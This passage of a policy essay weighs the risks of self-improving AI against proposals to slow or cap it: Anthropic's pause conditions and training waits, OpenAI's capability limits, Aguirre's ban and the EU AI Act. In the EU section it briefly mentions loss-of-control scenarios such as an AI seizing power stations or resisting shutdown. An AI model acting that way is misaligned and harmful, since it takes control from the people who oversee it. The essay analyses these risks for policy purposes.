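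Fear of being left behind weakens this conclusion. Suppose a country expects to lose a further 1 if only its rival has self-improving AI. With r = 3/2 and risks that add up, if the rival goes ahead, the country gets −2.5 by refraining and −2 by joining in. It therefore needs assurance that its rival will refrain too, as in the duplex. Many governments probably think they are in this position, since a rival with a large lead could take away most of their options.

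The game also leaves out people who have no button. With r = 1/4, the two players gain 1/2 each, but a bystander who shares the damage but not the benefit loses 1/2. An agreement among AI companies could likewise benefit all of them and still harm most people, which is a reason to settle the matter by law.

### The case for going ahead

Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers and gives three reasons for continuing. He thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, because superintelligent AI could cure diseases and end poverty. He thinks somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He also expects self-improvement to make AI safer, since he and his colleagues have built systems that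 automatically search for a model's failures so developers can fix them.

His first reason amounts to a low estimate of r, which may be right, but he offers no calculation. His second is the same as the neighbour's reason for lighting candles, and it supports starting only if one more start adds little risk. Acting on it can also make it true, since each company that does so gives the others more reason to believe it. Even if self-improvement is inevitable, it could be better to start two years later, when people know more.

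The third reason is stronger. Tools that find failures are useful whether or not anyone starts self-improvement. Conitzer's doubts are about a more ambitious plan, in which AI takes over all the research on keeping its successors aligned. Creating that AI would be the last part of the alignment work that people did themselves, and they could not correct a mistake in it later. He calls relying on this plan a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it is better than having no such process.

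### Proposals to limit or slow it

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting what kinds of AI anyone may build, based on three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable but can do nothing else. He would allow systems like these, require much stricter precautions for systems with two of the properties, and forbid systems with all three. Developers would also have to estimate the probability that a safeguard will fail and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that people can shut the system down.

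Aguirre's argument is close to Arrow and Fisher's. If people wait, they can still build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely, but they may never get another chance if they rush. He accepts that waiting would delay some cures. His proposal is hardest to apply to today's best AI agents, where it matters most, because they already have a good deal of all three properties and somebody would have to decide how much is too much. It also wouldn't stop every loss of options. Aguirre expects the AI he would permit to displace many workers and manipulate people's attention, and he suggests further remedies, such as public ownership of AI companies and assistants with a legal duty to serve their users.

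Other proposals would control the pace. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its conditions for a meaningful pause are demanding:

- Several well-resourced companies in several countries stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement states what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

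Verification is the hardest part of a coordinated pause, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but it took decades to build the means and the trust to do so. A single company could stop without waiting for an agreement, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company leads.

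In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They want "the option to buy time". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Three days later, Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

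Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed limiting the speed of AI development, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is in tension with Anthropic's June statement that the world should have the option to pause. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on self-improvement. According to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to improve the next one.

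Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Over 100 of its staff are also moving to safety work, Constantin reports.

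A fixed wait sets a maximum speed, however fast the AI works. If each model has to wait before it helps to build its successor, a year has room for this many generations at most:

| Wait | Most generations in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The limit matters most if each improvement comes faster than the last. The 14-day wait would hardly slow anyone down today. A wait also doesn't limit how big a step each generation takes, and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. Two weeks is a short time to examine a new kind of mind, and by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the wait is worth little unless evaluators can learn something important before it ends.

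On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limiting capability instead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI write in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

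OpenAI recognises that intent alignment doesn't guarantee human options, and its proposal is more directly about them than the others are. Where the limit falls depends on which people the AI is compared with. Better tools would automatically raise a limit based on people working with AI tools, while AI has already passed people working alone in many fields. A cap on superintelligence also wouldn't help dockers replaced by much simpler machines.

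### What existing rules could do

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as physical harm.

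The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, is more specific. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. An AI that took over power stations or resisted shutdown would clearly fall under loss of control. Harmful manipulation covers deliberate campaigns to distort what people believe, but probably not an honest AI adviser whose users slowly stop considering alternatives.

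None of the four covers the danger of a society that stops needing people. The Act's tools are poorly suited to that danger anyway, because they apply to model providers. A port that automates its cranes, a bank that closes its branches and a ministry that lets software judge benefit claims may all be using safe models lawfully. Restricting one model would just lead them to switch suppliers.

Self-improvement raises a different difficulty because most of it would happen before a model reached the market. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The same argument might apply to a model that a company used only to build its successor. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate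 both companies, which may show whether the argument holds.

International declarations so far contain few firm commitments. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). Alerts help with sudden events, but a gradual loss of options may never produce an incident to report.

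Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). Nobody has written the framework yet, so it could still include human options. Governments could, for instance, report how often people overturn automated decisions, and whether hospitals and tax offices can still run for a day without AI.

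### Whether a pause would itself cost people options

The best objection to a worldwide pause is that somebody would have to enforce it. The enforcers would need access to data centres and records of chip sales, and the power to stop work in countries that disagreed. If they could also use the most capable AI, they would be the kind of small group that needs nobody else's cooperation. Regulation is also hard to reverse because governments rarely repeal it, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out. Arrow and Fisher's argument for caution therefore applies to the pause as well as to the AI.

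Careful design could meet much of this objection. The pause could end on a fixed date unless national parliaments voted to renew it, so the option to build would return by default. Inspectors could have the power to halt a training run but not to run a model of their own, and a separate court could hear appeals. If the rules covered only the largest data centres, few people outside a handful of companies would lose any options. By the test of breadth, depth and reversibility, that loss is small compared with the one the pause guards against.

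This reply gets weaker the longer a pause lasts. As software improves, a dangerous model needs fewer computers, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of them. A body that starts by inspecting a few dozen data centres could end up wanting to inspect offices and homes. A pause of a year or two with a research plan is therefore much easier to defend than an indefinite one.

Delay also deprives people of options that AI would create. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI to give people far more capability and agency than steam or electricity did, and Clune writes of parents whose children are dying of leukaemia. In the invented example, the drop from 100 to 90 represents such losses. If a year's delay settled the question, going ahead at once would be better only if the delay reduced the gain to below 20. But people who die during that year lose all their options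 permanently, which an average doesn't show. Aguirre's remark that almost everyone would still get the benefits later is true only of those who survive the delay.

How much a pause on self-improvement would delay new medicine depends on how much of that medicine needs self-improving AI. Doctors and chemists would keep every AI system they have today, and the clinical trials that take up much of a new drug's development would take no longer. Governments could reduce the delay further by giving medical researchers priority on the computers that a pause left idle.
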